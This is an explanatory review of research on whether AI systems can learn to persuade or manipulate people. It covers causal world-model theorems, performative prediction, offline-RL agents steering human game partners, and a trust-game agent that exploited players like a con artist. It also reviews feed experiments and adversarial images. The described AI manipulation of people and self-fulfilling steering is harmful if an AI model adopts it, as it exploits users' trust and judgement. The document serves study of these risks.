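This supports part of Trevor's case, because the objection that AI systems learn "only correlation" doesn't apply to a platform that experiments on its users. But the effects, though well measured, are small. In the 663 Facebook trials, the median campaign produced about two extra purchases, or similar final steps, for every 10,000 people who saw the advert.

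### Can a system learn persuasion without practice?

Language models learn mostly from text, and may then train against a second model that imitates human preferences. They get almost no chance to say something to a person, see what happens and try something else, which is how salespeople learn. Some people who write about AI persuasion think this is a serious handicap. To give a model that practice, a company would have to pay huge numbers of people to be its targets, or find a cheap substitute for them. These writers think neither is likely to work well, and that even very advanced AI systems may stay socially clumsy.

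Text describes many interventions and their results. Someone who reads about the Michigan experiment can learn that letters showing people's voting records raise turnout, without sending any. A language model reads thousands of reports like that, along with sales manuals and the memoirs of fraudsters. In 2024, Luke Hewitt, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues tested how much a model learns this way by asking GPT-4 to predict the results of 70 survey experiments run in the United States. Its predictions correlated at 0.85 with the measured effects (1 would be a perfect match), and they were about as accurate for studies that were still unpublished when its training ended. This is strong evidence that a text predictor can acquire some knowledge of P(y | do(x)), the probability of an outcome given an intervention. However, the experiments mostly measured small shifts in survey answers, while a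 conversation with a reluctant person requires many decisions in a row.

Another reply is that general ability transfers. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was first built for translating text, and it has since learned to recognise images and play games with almost no changes. A system that understands people well in general might need little practice at persuading them. It might also persuade without social skill, by producing more relevant facts more quickly than a person can. The experiment in which an AI system drew larger donations than professional canvassers counts against the view that lack of practice keeps AI systems weak, but it does not show which of these explanations is right.

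A company could also simulate the practice by having one AI system try to persuade another. This is inexpensive, but the simulated listener is itself a predictive model and can make the same mistake as the charity. If it was trained on the charity's log, it may treat an emotional appeal as a sign that it is playing a sympathetic person, and donate 42% of the time. A persuader that practised on it would learn to send emotional appeals, but real people would not respond to them. Simulation should work better if the company fixes the listener's character in advance, so that the listener can't infer it from the message.

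Companies also have enormous numbers of real conversations between chatbots and users. In a few of them, a user starts on one side of a question and ends by writing something like "you've convinced me", and a company could look for what led to those endings. In one respect these records are much better than the charity's. A chatbot chooses its reply from the text in front of it, plus an element of chance, so the record contains nearly everything that affected the choice. Similar conversations also sometimes get different replies, so both conditions for learning from observation nearly hold. The records are weaker on outcomes, because few people say that they have changed their minds and annoyed users may just close the window. Some companies also train chatbots on users' approval, which gives them practice at pleasing people, though not necessarily at persuading them.

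The lack-of-practice argument is about how developers have mostly trained language models so far. It gives some reason to expect the models to be worse at long, difficult persuasion than their general knowledge would suggest, but nothing in the argument would stop a company from supplying the practice.

### What the causal world model theorem proves

Even if prediction alone doesn't guarantee causal knowledge, the ability to keep making good decisions when surroundings change might. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves a theorem about agents with this ability.

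Richens and Everitt studied an agent that observes some facts, makes a decision and gets a score. Someone then changes the agent's surroundings, for instance by forcing one factor to take a particular value, and tells the agent what has changed, but the agent cannot retrain. Its "regret" is the amount by which its average score falls short of the best possible. Richens and Everitt showed that, for almost all decision tasks of this kind, if an agent has no regret under any such change or random mixture of changes, its decisions contain enough information to reconstruct a full causal model of everything that affects its score. That model includes which factors influence which, and how strongly. If the regret is small but not zero, the reconstruction is approximate, and its errors grow in proportion to the regret.

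The charity can illustrate how the proof works. Suppose that the agent bets on whether a person will donate, and scores a point if it is right. The charity sends the appeal to everyone. With probability q, a sponsor also makes a donation in the person's name, whatever that person does. The chance of a donation is then

q + (1 − q) × 0.30

The best bet changes from "no" to "yes" when the probability of "yes" passes one half, at a q of about 29%. Someone who sees where the agent switches can calculate the 30% figure from that switching point. An agent that relied on the log's 42% would switch at about 14%, and would bet badly whenever q was between 14% and 29%. An agent that always bets well must therefore be using the correct causal figure, even if its makers never taught it anything about causes.

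If the theorem carries over to people, a system that could reliably influence them in situations unlike its training would have to contain something like a causal model of how they respond. Richens and Everitt also proved a converse, which is more worrying. An agent with the causal model can find good decisions for any other goal that depends on the same factors, without further data. A system that learned an accurate model of its students in order to teach them could in principle use it to manipulate them.

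The theorem does not show that present systems have such a model. It applies to agents that cope with a very large set of changes, including changes to every factor in the environment, and nobody has shown that a chatbot comes close to this with human psychology. It also does not solve the charity's problem because, as Richens and Everitt point out, an agent cannot learn a causal model if its training data don't contain enough information to identify one. An earlier theorem, by Elias Bareinboim and colleagues, established that observational data are almost never enough to answer every question about interventions.

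The theorem also leaves out the most relevant kind of task. It covers decisions that do not affect the environment, such as a forecast or a diagnosis, whereas the whole point of persuasion is to change the listener. Richens and Everitt expected that others could extend it. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a related result for agents that do act on their surroundings. If an agent can reach goals that require several steps in sequence, an outsider can extract from its behaviour a model of what each action leads to. The maximum error in each estimated probability is

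√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

where P is the true probability that an action has a given result, n is the largest number of steps in the goals the agent can handle, and δ is its failure rate relative to the best possible agent. Suppose that P is 0.3 and the agent handles goals of up to 101 steps with a failure rate of 10%. The extracted figure is then off by at most 7 percentage points. If the agent handles only two steps, the error could be as large as 65 points even if it never does worse than the best possible agent. For agents that care only about the immediate result of an action, Richens and colleagues proved that nobody can extract any useful model from their choices.

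This suggests that some kinds of AI influence require a better model of people than others. A system that picks whichever headline gets the next click may have no general understanding of its readers. One that could reliably lead a sceptic into a cult through months of small steps would need a good model of how that person changes. But Richens and colleagues assume that the agent can observe its environment completely, that the environment follows fixed rules, and that the agent can always get from any state to any other. People hide their thoughts and change their habits, and a person who has caught someone lying can't return to their state before the lie. The result is therefore at most a rough guide when the target is a person.

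An experiment cited by Richens and Everitt provides some direct evidence that predictors form internal models. A small language model learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. The researchers found a representation of the board inside it, and when they altered that representation, the predicted moves changed to match. But the moves in an Othello game determine the whole position, whereas records of human behaviour leave out most of what people were thinking.

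### Would a pure predictor make people more predictable?

So far, steering has required someone who wants it. Another worry is that a system trained only to predict people accurately could start steering them without being asked, because it could improve its accuracy by getting them to behave as it predicted.

Some forecasts change what they forecast. A navigation app predicts that a road will be clear, and so many drivers take it that it jams. Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic and colleagues named this "performative prediction" in a 2020 paper. Suppose a charity publishes a yearly forecast of the share of a town that will donate, and the townspeople like to do what their neighbours do. If the forecast is zero, 20% donate, and each ten points added to the forecast adds five to the result. A forecast of 20% leads to 30%. If the charity retrains its software on each year's result, it will forecast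 30% and get 35%, then forecast 35% and get 37.5%, and so on. The figures settle at 40%, where the forecast and the outcome agree. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining settles like this under certain conditions, chiefly that people don't react too strongly to the forecasts.

Suppose the charity tries many versions of the software and keeps the one with the smallest error. To measure the error, it counts each donor as 1 and everyone else as 0, subtracts the forecast, squares the difference and averages the results. When the forecast is 40%, the average is 0.24. A version that always forecasts 0% is wrong, because 20% of the town still donates, but its average error is only 0.20. It wins because its forecast discourages people from donating, and when fewer people donate, the town is more uniform and so easier to predict. This happens even though nobody at the charity wanted fewer donations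 and the software doesn't need to understand what it is doing.

Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, explored this worry in "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic" (2019), a short story posted on LessWrong. Its characters discuss an imaginary machine that learns to forecast anything, and whether training it for accuracy would favour self-fulfilling prophecies. The parts of such a machine can be compared to traders in a betting market, who can profit by knowing the future but also by making their bets come true.

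That depends a good deal on how the system is trained. A language model trained only to predict existing text has no incentive to steer anyone, because its outputs can't change that text and training never rewards it for affecting a reader. An incentive appears when a company releases several versions of a system and keeps whichever predicts its users best, because a version that narrows people's tastes will look more accurate. David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike demonstrated something similar in small simulated environments in 2020. When they added an outer process that selected among learning systems, the systems began to exploit their influence on future data. The experiment showed that the incentive can be real, but the simulated people in it were extremely simple.

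A stronger version of the worry is that a powerful predictor would learn on its own that influencing the world improves its score. The best argument against this comes from Cohen's *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, an early draft that had not been peer reviewed. Suppose part of a predictor decides what to compute next. That part needs a model of how its choices affect the computation, and a detailed model of the world, since the world produces the data. But it never needs a model of how its choices affect the world, because during training those effects don't change its score. Including one would make the predictor more complex without improving its score, so Cohen expects training to leave it out. The argument seems convincing for a system that learns from a fixed set of records. It is weaker for one that keeps learning after release, when its outputs do affect the data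 that follow.

Cohen considers whether an AI system that imitates humans might kill everyone. His central argument is that no human has ever done so, so a system that did would be a very poor imitation. The same reasoning applies to mind control, since the records contain no example of it to imitate. Asking a model for something superhuman, such as the words of an irresistible hypnotist, doesn't help, because the model would produce what a human author would write, and human authors don't know any irresistible words.

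Imitation can still be dangerous at the human level. A model that predicts what a skilled fraudster would write next can also write it, so anyone who asks it for the next line of a conversation can use it to influence people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, argued in 2023 that prediction can in principle require more ability than imitation. When researchers publish a trial of fifty persuasive messages, the table of results is part of the text that a model has to predict. To predict it well, the model would have to know which message worked best, which the researchers did not know when they wrote the messages. A very good predictor of such tables could rank new messages better than the people who wrote them. How useful that would be depends on how far messages can shift people, and most trials so far record shifts of a few points.

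## Have systems trained on recorded behaviour managed to steer people?

Some researchers have gone beyond prediction and tested whether software trained on records of people's behaviour can change what people outside those records do. The two clearest tests used simple games because researchers can record every move and measure exactly how far the software shifts players' choices.

### Learning to influence a cooking partner

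*Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Levine and Dragan, 2023) used a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two players share a small kitchen. They put three onions or tomatoes in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it on a plate and deliver it. At each step a player can move in one of four directions, stand still, or interact with whatever is in front of them.

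The researchers recorded pairs of people playing 25 episodes of 1,200 steps each. In 20 episodes, both players tried only to deliver soup. In the other five, one player also earned a little for moving ingredients onto counters, and the partner didn't know this. Players mostly reacted to each other and rarely tried to change what their partner was doing.

Hong and colleagues then changed the rules. In one kitchen, soup counted double if the software's human partner delivered it. In another, it counted double if it contained only tomatoes. The software had to learn from the old recordings, rescored under the new rules, how to get its partner to do what earned more points.

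It used offline reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high score, whereas the offline kind learns from a fixed set of records and never gets to try anything. For every move in every situation, it estimates a number called Q, the total score that will follow if the player makes that move and the software chooses the later ones. Training repeatedly adjusts the estimates towards this rule:

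Q(situation, move) = points earned now + 0.99 × Q(next situation, next move)

The factor of 0.99 makes later points count slightly less than immediate ones.

Suppose a soup delivered by the partner is worth 100 points. In one recording, a player picks up a plate by mistake, leaves it on the counter and goes to fetch onions. In other recordings, players who happen to have a plate beside them pick it up and deliver a soup about half the time. Ignoring the time the delivery takes, having a plate beside the partner is then worth about 50 points. Putting a plate there is one step earlier, so it is worth 0.99 × 50, or 49.5 points. The software would therefore learn to leave plates beside its partner, although nobody in the recordings did so on purpose. Researchers call this "stitching" because it joins the start of one episode to the end of another. Software that only imitated the recordings would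 leave plates on counters about as rarely as people did.

Learning from records has a weakness, which is that the software favours moves with high estimates, and the estimates are least reliable for moves that nobody in the recordings tried. A player who can experiment soon discovers that a supposedly brilliant move is useless, but an offline learner never does. Hong and colleagues dealt with this by using conservative Q-learning, an algorithm that adds a penalty during training:

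α × (log Σ exp Q(every possible move) − Q(the recorded move))

The first term inside the brackets is close to the highest of the six estimates when one is well above the rest, and α sets the strength of the penalty. If the recorded move has an estimate of 10 and an untried move has 30, the penalty is about 20α, and training shrinks it by lowering the 30 and raising the 10. If the recorded move has by far the highest estimate, the penalty is almost zero. The software therefore mostly chooses moves that people made in similar situations, but can combine them in new sequences.

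Ten people then played alongside the software, in 30 games of 400 steps for each method and kitchen. The offline learner scored higher than software that imitated all the recordings, software that imitated only the ten best, and software that had practised with other programs in a simulator. Its lead was bigger under the changed rules than under the original rules. Hong and colleagues show the scores as bar charts, without exact figures. In one game, the software put a plate on the counter near its partner and went to get more ingredients. The partner dropped an onion, picked up the plate and served the soup. The researchers found no one passing a plate this way in the recordings.

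### Changing a partner's habits

Changing a player's plans is harder than getting them to pick up one plate. A player who prefers onions will keep fetching them, and the software's best response depends on the player's current intention, which it cannot see. In a second experiment, Hong and colleagues trained a network to compress the last four situations into eight numbers that helped predict the player's next move. Training also penalised abrupt changes in these numbers from one step to the next. The software then chose its moves based on the numbers and the state of the kitchen.

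Tomato soup again counted double. The software learned to stand between its partner and the onions when the partner seemed to be heading for them, and to return to its own work once the partner turned towards the tomatoes. In these recordings, one player in each pair knew about the tomato bonus, while the other knew only that some information was missing. The informed player therefore had more reason to try to influence the other than players in the first set did.

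The software that modelled its partner's intentions scored highest with the same ten people. Software that received the same recent history, but was not separately trained to predict the partner, came second. Plain offline learning and imitation scored far lower than both.

A system might score well through skilful cooking rather than influence, so Hong and colleagues also paired each system with a program that always fetched onions and could not be influenced. All the systems then scored about the same, which is good evidence that the extra points came from changes in what people did. The researchers also note that scores were much higher in the last 100 steps of a game than in the first 100, but this is weaker evidence because people get better at a game with practice.

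The experiment supports the claim that a system can learn to influence people from records that contain no skilled influence. But it had few players, the "long-term" influence lasted for part of a single short game, and the players had no reason to resist because they wanted a good score too.

### Exploiting an imitation of people

An earlier experiment did give software a goal that conflicted with people's interests. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, trained one neural network to imitate people playing a game, trained a second to exploit the first, and then tested the second on new people. The second network needed hundreds of thousands of training steps, far too many to run with real players.

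The imitation method came from *Models that learn how humans learn* (Dezfouli, Griffiths and colleagues, 2019). The researchers had recorded 101 people, about two thirds of them with depression or bipolar disorder, pressing one of two buttons to win snacks. A small network trained to predict each person's next press did better than the standard psychological models. For instance, healthy players were less likely to press a button again straight after it had won them a snack. The network reproduced this habit, whereas the simplest standard models could only produce the opposite.

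The 2020 experiment began with a similar game. People chose between two squares on a screen 100 times and earned a cent for each win. Before each choice, the software secretly decided whether each square would win if chosen. Its goal was to get people to choose one square, the target, as often as possible, but it had to make each square a winner exactly 25 times. The imitator had learned from 484 people, and the researchers tested the software on 157 others. They chose the target 70% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the wins came at random.

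The software usually started by making the target win several times in a row. Once a person had settled on the target, the software used up the other square's wins when the person was unlikely to choose that square. Some imitated players tended to try the other square once and then go right back to the target, so the software put a win on the other square just after they had left it.

These tactics exploited the habits of the particular learner they were trained against. The researchers also trained a version of the software against Q-learning, a simple learning algorithm often used as a model of human choice. That version got the imitation of people to choose the target only 58% of the time, and the version trained against the imitation got Q-learning to choose it only 55% of the time.

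In the second game, people had to press the space bar when they saw a common shape and hold back when they saw a rare one. One in ten of the 350 shapes was rare. The software could change only the order of the shapes and had no information about how each person was doing. It spread the rare shapes through the task but put more of them towards the end, where people in the training data had made more mistakes. The 139 people who saw this order made 11.7 mistakes on average, compared with 9.5 for people who saw a random order.

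That is only about two extra mistakes in 350 attempts, but of the three games, this one comes closest to bypassing a person's judgement, because the shapes appear too quickly for much thought. Angeliki Lazaridou, a DeepMind researcher who was not involved, said in proto.life's *Artificial Intelligence Is Learning to Manipulate You* that knowing about the trick wouldn't help her do better.

The third game was about trust. In each of ten rounds, a person received 20 units of money and could invest any part of it with the software. The experimenters tripled the investment, and the software decided how much to return. One version of the software aimed to earn as much as possible for itself, and another aimed to make the two players' earnings equal. Proto.life gives approximate earnings, compared with a version that repaid at random:

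| How the software repaid | Software earned | Person earned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| To maximise its own earnings | 270 | 145 | 415 |
| To equalise earnings | 230 | 240 | 470 |
| At random | 190 | 260 | 450 |

People who played against the selfish version ended up with about 55 units less than the 200 they would have had if they had never invested. The selfish version used the same method as human con artists, repaying generously at first, cutting its repayments sharply once people had come to trust it, and returning nothing in the last round.

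However, the selfish version did not get people to invest more than the random one did. Each unit invested adds two units to the total, so, judging from the totals, people invested about 108 units with the selfish version and 125 with the random one. The selfish version earned more because it kept more of the money. Dezfouli and colleagues compared it with random repayments but not with a simple fixed rule, such as always returning a quarter, which might have done nearly as well.

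Across the games, the software did somewhat worse with people than with the imitation. In the game with two squares, it got the imitation to choose the target 76% of the time. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the people in the tests may have differed from those in the training data. They also warn that an imitator learns from ordinary play, so its predictions may be poor in the unusual situations a manipulator creates.

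### Do feeds already steer opinion?

Trevor's posts were mainly about social media feeds. The largest platforms use software to choose and order the posts in each user's feed, mostly by predicting what that user will look at, like or reply to. Researchers have tested how much this affects political opinion by changing the feeds of randomly chosen users.

During the 2020 American election, academics ran several such experiments in cooperation with Meta. Guess and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, moved some Facebook and Instagram users to feeds that showed the newest posts first. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political content and more posts from untrustworthy sources. Another experiment, on about 23,000 Facebook users, removed reshared posts from some users' feeds for three months (Princeton SPIA, 2023).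 A third experiment showed users fewer posts from sources that shared their politics (Niskanen Center, *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*). None of the three changes detectably altered people's political attitudes.

These results are evidence against the idea that the feeds strongly influenced what people thought, since taking users off them for three months had almost no effect. But Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out that Facebook had temporarily changed its algorithm after the election to reduce false claims of voter fraud. Guess and colleagues had therefore partly compared the newest-first feed with a version of the normal one designed to limit those claims more than usual.

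A later experiment on X, formerly Twitter, suggests another reason for caution. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid 4,965 American users to stay on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in summer 2023. They did not need X's cooperation because users could switch between the feeds themselves.

Turning the algorithm off had no detectable effect on opinions, as on Facebook, but turning it on shifted some of them. Among people who had used the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime. They were also 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president,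 Volodymyr Zelensky. Neither party loyalty nor hostility to the other party changed.

Gauthier and colleagues think the difference between switching the algorithm on and switching it off comes partly from the accounts people follow. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithm showed more posts by political activists and less than half as many by news organisations. People new to the algorithm began to follow conservative activists, whose posts then stayed in their feeds even in chronological order. If Facebook's algorithm had a similar lasting influence, turning it off for three months would not have revealed that influence.

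The switching-on result comes from about 1,200 people who had chosen the chronological feed, unlike three quarters of users. They may have reacted differently from most users, and the researchers could correct only for the characteristics they had measured. The shift also seems to have come mainly from Republicans and independents, who were already more open to conservative messages.

These experiments switched a platform's own algorithm on or off. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues instead changed the order of posts. During the summer of the 2024 presidential campaign, 1,256 X users who identified as Democrats or Republicans installed a browser extension that reordered their feeds as they loaded. *Science* published the experiment in 2025 under a different title.

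A language model checked each political post for eight warning signs, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to working across party lines, and flagged those that showed at least four. Flagged posts made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw. After three days without changes, the extension moved flagged posts far down some participants' feeds for a week, so they saw 91% fewer of them than a control group did. For other participants, it added about 11 flagged posts a day that matched their own politics, raising their exposure by 23%. Control groups kept their normal feeds.

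People who saw fewer of these posts rated the opposing party 2.1 degrees warmer on a scale from 0 to 100, and people who saw more rated it 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare the size of these changes to about three years of the long-term growth in hostility between American parties. Both estimates are imprecise (the first could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 4 degrees). Participants answered the last survey the day after the experiment, so nobody knows how long the change lasted. The extra anger and sadness people reported while scrolling had no detectable effect on how they described the week's emotions afterwards.

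About three quarters of the participants said they had not noticed any effect on their experience of X. This supports one part of Trevor's argument, because a platform could evidently change people's feelings about a political party without most of them realising. The change was too small to support talk of mind control. Seven weeks of X's algorithm changed a net of about one answer in twenty on current controversies. Neither X experiment measured how people voted.

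Software trained directly to change opinions would probably do so better than the platforms' algorithms, which aim at engagement, since even a simple rule for reordering posts had a measurable effect within a week. Nobody has published a test of a feed trained to change opinions, so any estimate of how much better it would do is a guess.

### From six moves to open conversation

Conversation is much harder to learn from records than a cooking game. A player in Overcooked has six options at each step, and the first set of recordings covered 30,000 steps, so each option appears often in many situations. A program that writes a 20-word sentence from a vocabulary of 50,000 words has about 10⁹⁴ possible strings to choose from. Most are gibberish, but even sensible sentences of that length seldom occur twice in the same situation, so the software has to generalise from similar examples.

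The game's record is also unusually complete. Hong and colleagues described the kitchen with 64 numbers, which cover nearly everything that could affect either player's next move, and they knew the score at every step. Confounding is therefore a much smaller problem here than in sales transcripts.

Some experiments have used recorded language to steer people. Proto.life describes a word game called Adversarial Taboo, in which an attacker tries to get a defender to say a secret word, and the defender tries to guess the word before saying it by accident. The attacking program did no learning. It searched Reddit discussions for comments that had received replies containing the secret word, and repeated one of those comments at each turn. It won 46% of games against human defenders, lost 10% and drew the rest. A large language model playing defender lost only 29% of its games. Getting someone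 to say a common noun is a very small influence, but the defenders were trying to avoid saying it.

Cicero, a system that Meta presented in 2022, plays Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and then all move at once. Its developers trained it on the moves and messages of about 40,000 online games between people, then improved its strategy by having it play against itself. In 40 games in an online league, it scored more than twice the average of its human opponents. Wichayaporn Wongkamjan and colleagues ran two dozen further games with people in 2024 and concluded that Cicero won mainly by better tactics and was still poor at persuading and deceiving. Cicero's language model was weak by today's standards, so this finding is little evidence of what current models could do in its place.

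The closest successor to the Overcooked experiment, *Interactive Dialogue Agents via Reinforcement Learning on Hindsight Regenerations* (2024), trained on logged dialogue. Joey Hong, Jessica Lin, Anca Dragan and Sergey Levine started with records of people asking others to give to charity or comforting someone in distress. A language model found points in each conversation where the speaker could have done better, wrote an improved line and generated the rest of the conversation. The researchers then applied offline reinforcement learning to the enlarged collection. In a study with real users, the resulting agent did better than both a language model that simply followed instructions and one trained on the unaltered records. The method's weakness is that the listener's generated replies may be as unreliable as those of any simulated listener.

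Conservative Q-learning and similar methods also limit how persuasive such systems can become, because they assign low value to actions that people haven't been seen to take in similar circumstances. They still allow new combinations of ordinary acts, such as passing a plate, and perhaps of ordinary arguments. But a system trained this way would avoid trying a sound that made a stranger's arm move, because it would have no evidence that the sound worked.

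## Can images or sentences be optimised to act directly on the brain?

Recordings of ordinary behaviour contain no sound that makes a stranger's arm move, but someone might find an input that does by building a model of the brain and searching it for strange inputs. They could try millions of images or sentences on the model and test only the best candidates on people. This version of the claim comes closest to the popular idea of hypnosis. Real hypnosis mostly depends on a willing listener, whereas this kind of input would work without persuading its target or giving them a chance to refuse.

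Researchers have done parts of this. Some have altered images so that people see them differently, and others have used models to raise the activity of chosen brain cells. Making a person carry out a chosen action is much harder, and nobody has reported doing it with a designed image or sentence.

### How to fool a neural network

An adversarial example is an input altered, often imperceptibly, so that a neural network misclassifies it. In the best-known case, a network that correctly labels a photograph of a panda labels it a gibbon after a change about as small as an ordinary image file can store.

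The attacker starts with an image classifier, a network that gives each possible label a probability. To a computer, a photograph is a list of numbers from 0 to 255, three for each pixel. Suppose the attacker wants the network to see a truck in a picture of a bear. They calculate how the probability of "truck" would change if each number rose slightly, nudge every number in the direction that helps, and repeat. In symbols, they look for the altered picture X′ that minimises

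−log P(truck | X′)

while no number moves more than a set amount, ε, from its original value.

Tiny changes to an image can have a large effect because there are so many of them. A very simple classifier might multiply each number in an image by a weight of either +0.0001 or −0.0001 and add up the results to get a "truck" score. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers. If the attacker raises every number with a positive weight by 2 and lowers all the others by 2, the score rises by 150,528 × 2 × 0.0001, or about 30 points. If they change every number by 2 in a random direction, the changes mostly cancel out and the score typically moves by less than 0.1. Real networks are much more complicated, but the example shows how a designed pattern can have a much larger effect than the same amount of random noise.

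The attacker needs the network's internal numbers to do this calculation, and nobody has the equivalent for a human brain. But adversarial images often work on networks they were not made for, including networks with a different design or different training data. An image that fools several networks is more likely to fool another. The question is whether such an image can also fool people.

### Can the same images fool people?

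In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues made images that fooled ten classifiers at once. They gave each classifier an extra first layer that blurred the image away from its centre, as the eye does. They changed pixel values by up to 32, which leaves a visible texture, but people with enough time can still recognise the animal. Then 38 people saw each image for about a fifteenth of a second, followed by flickering noise, and pressed a button to say whether it was, for instance, a cat or a dog.

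The patterns might cause mistakes simply by spoiling the image, so the researchers also added the same patterns upside down, which had almost no effect on the networks. People made more mistakes when the patterns were the right way up. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports what appears to be the same experiment and puts the difference at 4 to 9 percentage points.

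In other trials, neither answer was correct. People might see an aeroplane altered to look like a dog to the networks, and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". They picked the targeted animal more often than chance, so the pattern influenced which mistakes they made as well as causing mistakes. The bias was clear in people's quicker answers but not in their slowest ones, and typical images from the experiment did not fool people who had unlimited time.

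Veerabadran and colleagues then removed the time limit and made the changes much smaller. In each of three main experiments, nearly 400 people compared two almost identical versions of the same photograph. Both might show an omelette, one altered so that networks would classify it as a cat and the other so that they would classify it as a truck. The participants said which looked more like a cat. Since neither does, even a very weak influence can decide the answer.

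With pixel changes of at most 2 levels out of 255, people chose the targeted image on 52% of trials, where chance was 50%. A neural network that the researchers had not used to make the images chose it on 85.3%. The bias in people grew with larger changes, up to 16 levels, and averaged 5 to 7 percentage points across the four sizes tested.

These effects are small but probably real, since they appeared in every category and under several controls. They also only swayed people who otherwise had no clear preference. People asked to identify a single altered image made relatively few mistakes, even with the largest changes. A company that altered millions of product photographs this way might gain a few sales from undecided shoppers, but no one has tested whether the effect carries over to real choices.

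### Stronger effects from better models of sight

Researchers have since changed human perception much more by using different networks. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, used "robustified" networks, which are trained on adversarial images paired with the correct labels. These networks learn to ignore many of the faint patterns that fool ordinary networks, so an attacker has to make a more substantial change to the image.

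The researchers altered photographs of animals and showed each for a fifth of a second to people recruited online, who chose among nine categories. People failed to name the original animal about 90% of the time when the changes were meant only to disrupt recognition. Changes meant to make people see a particular animal led them to choose it about 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Images altered using an ordinary network had almost no effect. Blending in part of a real photograph of the target animal, with the same total amount of change, also had no effect.

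These changes were much larger than those that gave the 52% result. Gaziv and colleagues limited the total distance between the original and altered images to 30, on a scale where two unrelated photographs are typically 130 apart. Spread evenly over the image, that is about 20 levels out of 255 for each colour value, or ten times the smallest change that Veerabadran and colleagues used. The changes added recognisable features of the new animal to the picture, so a person who answers "bird" may be describing it fairly.

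Robustified networks are also still poor guides to human sight in some respects. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) tested four of them on 1,008 computer-generated pictures, each designed to make two of the networks confidently disagree about its label. Sixty people then chose between the two labels. Each network matched people's answers between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time on the pictures designed to make it disagree with another network. The majority view of the other participants matched people's answers at least 85% of the time.

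When two networks always disagree, their scores have to average 50%. A network that saw as people do would still have scored about 86%, far above its rivals, but none scored that high. An attacker who relied on one of these networks would find many pictures that changed the network's answer but not people's.

### Driving chosen brain cells

A designer could also target the brain's activity. In 2019 Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and James DiCarlo showed monkeys natural pictures while recording from electrodes in V4, a region about halfway along the pathway that monkeys and people use to recognise objects. They fitted a neural network to predict how strongly the cells at each electrode would respond, then used the network to generate new pictures that would make chosen cells fire as much as possible. These looked like abstract textures and typically drove the cells about 39% above their strongest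 response to any of the natural pictures.

Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, used nearly invisible changes to ordinary photographs instead, and aimed at the last stage of the same pathway, the inferior temporal cortex. On the first day of each experiment, a monkey looked at more than 10,000 photographs while the researchers recorded from about ten sites. Overnight, they fitted a robustified network to the recordings and used it to search for changes to new photographs. For each possible change, the network predicted

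Δ = f(photograph + change) − f(photograph)

where f gives the activity at all the sites. The search favoured changes that raised activity at the chosen site, or in a chosen pattern across several sites, and penalised those that disturbed anything else too much. On the second day, the monkey saw the original and altered photographs.

Cells at one site normally fired between 54 and 294 times a second, depending on the photograph. Photographs altered to target that site raised its firing to an average of 514 times a second. When the researchers targeted patterns across ten sites, activity typically shifted in the intended direction by 2.7 standard deviations of its normal variation, about two and a half times the unwanted shift in other directions. In one demonstration, they used sequences of pictures to spell out the logo of their university, MIT, in the pattern of activity.

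These results show that a picture can be altered to strongly affect chosen brain cells without looking noticeably different. This is better evidence for a hidden way to influence the brain than any of the experiments on human perception. But the method needed surgically implanted electrodes and a day of recordings from the same animal, and it controlled only about ten sites in a region of roughly 10 million neurons. The network also overestimated the size of the effects. No fixed pattern added to every photograph was predicted to work, so the researchers had to design a new change for each one. This method is therefore unlikely to produce a secret signal that an attacker could insert into any video.

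The researchers also did not test whether the monkeys saw or did anything differently. They suggest that many different states of the inferior temporal cortex may correspond to the same visual experience, which would explain how the cells' activity could change so much while the pictures looked almost the same.

### Brain models for people

Researchers can rarely put electrodes in healthy people, so most human studies use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow. Blood flow lags brain activity by several seconds, and the scan blurs together the activity of a great many cells. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) used models of the human brain regions that respond to faces, bodies and scenes to design faint changes to images. The paper acknowledges that the effect of these changes on the real brain regions is unknown.

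Sentences have worked better. In 2024 Greta Tuckute and colleagues published an experiment on the language network, a set of brain areas that respond strongly to reading and listening. Five people read 1,000 varied sentences in a scanner, and the researchers fitted a model that predicted the strength of their brain responses from the internal activity of GPT-2 XL, an early language model. They used the fitted model to search about 1.8 million sentences for those likely to produce the strongest and weakest responses, then showed these to new people. The sentences chosen for strong responses produced a response about 86% higher than the original sentences, and those chosen for weak responses produced one about 98% lower.

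Those numbers are large, but the sentences are harmless. "Turin loves me not, nor will" increased the network's response, and "We were sitting on the couch" reduced it. The language network seems to respond most strongly to sentences that are surprising or slightly ungrammatical but not complete nonsense. Badly translated instructions probably produce a similar response in people who puzzle over them, but that response doesn't make people obey the instructions.

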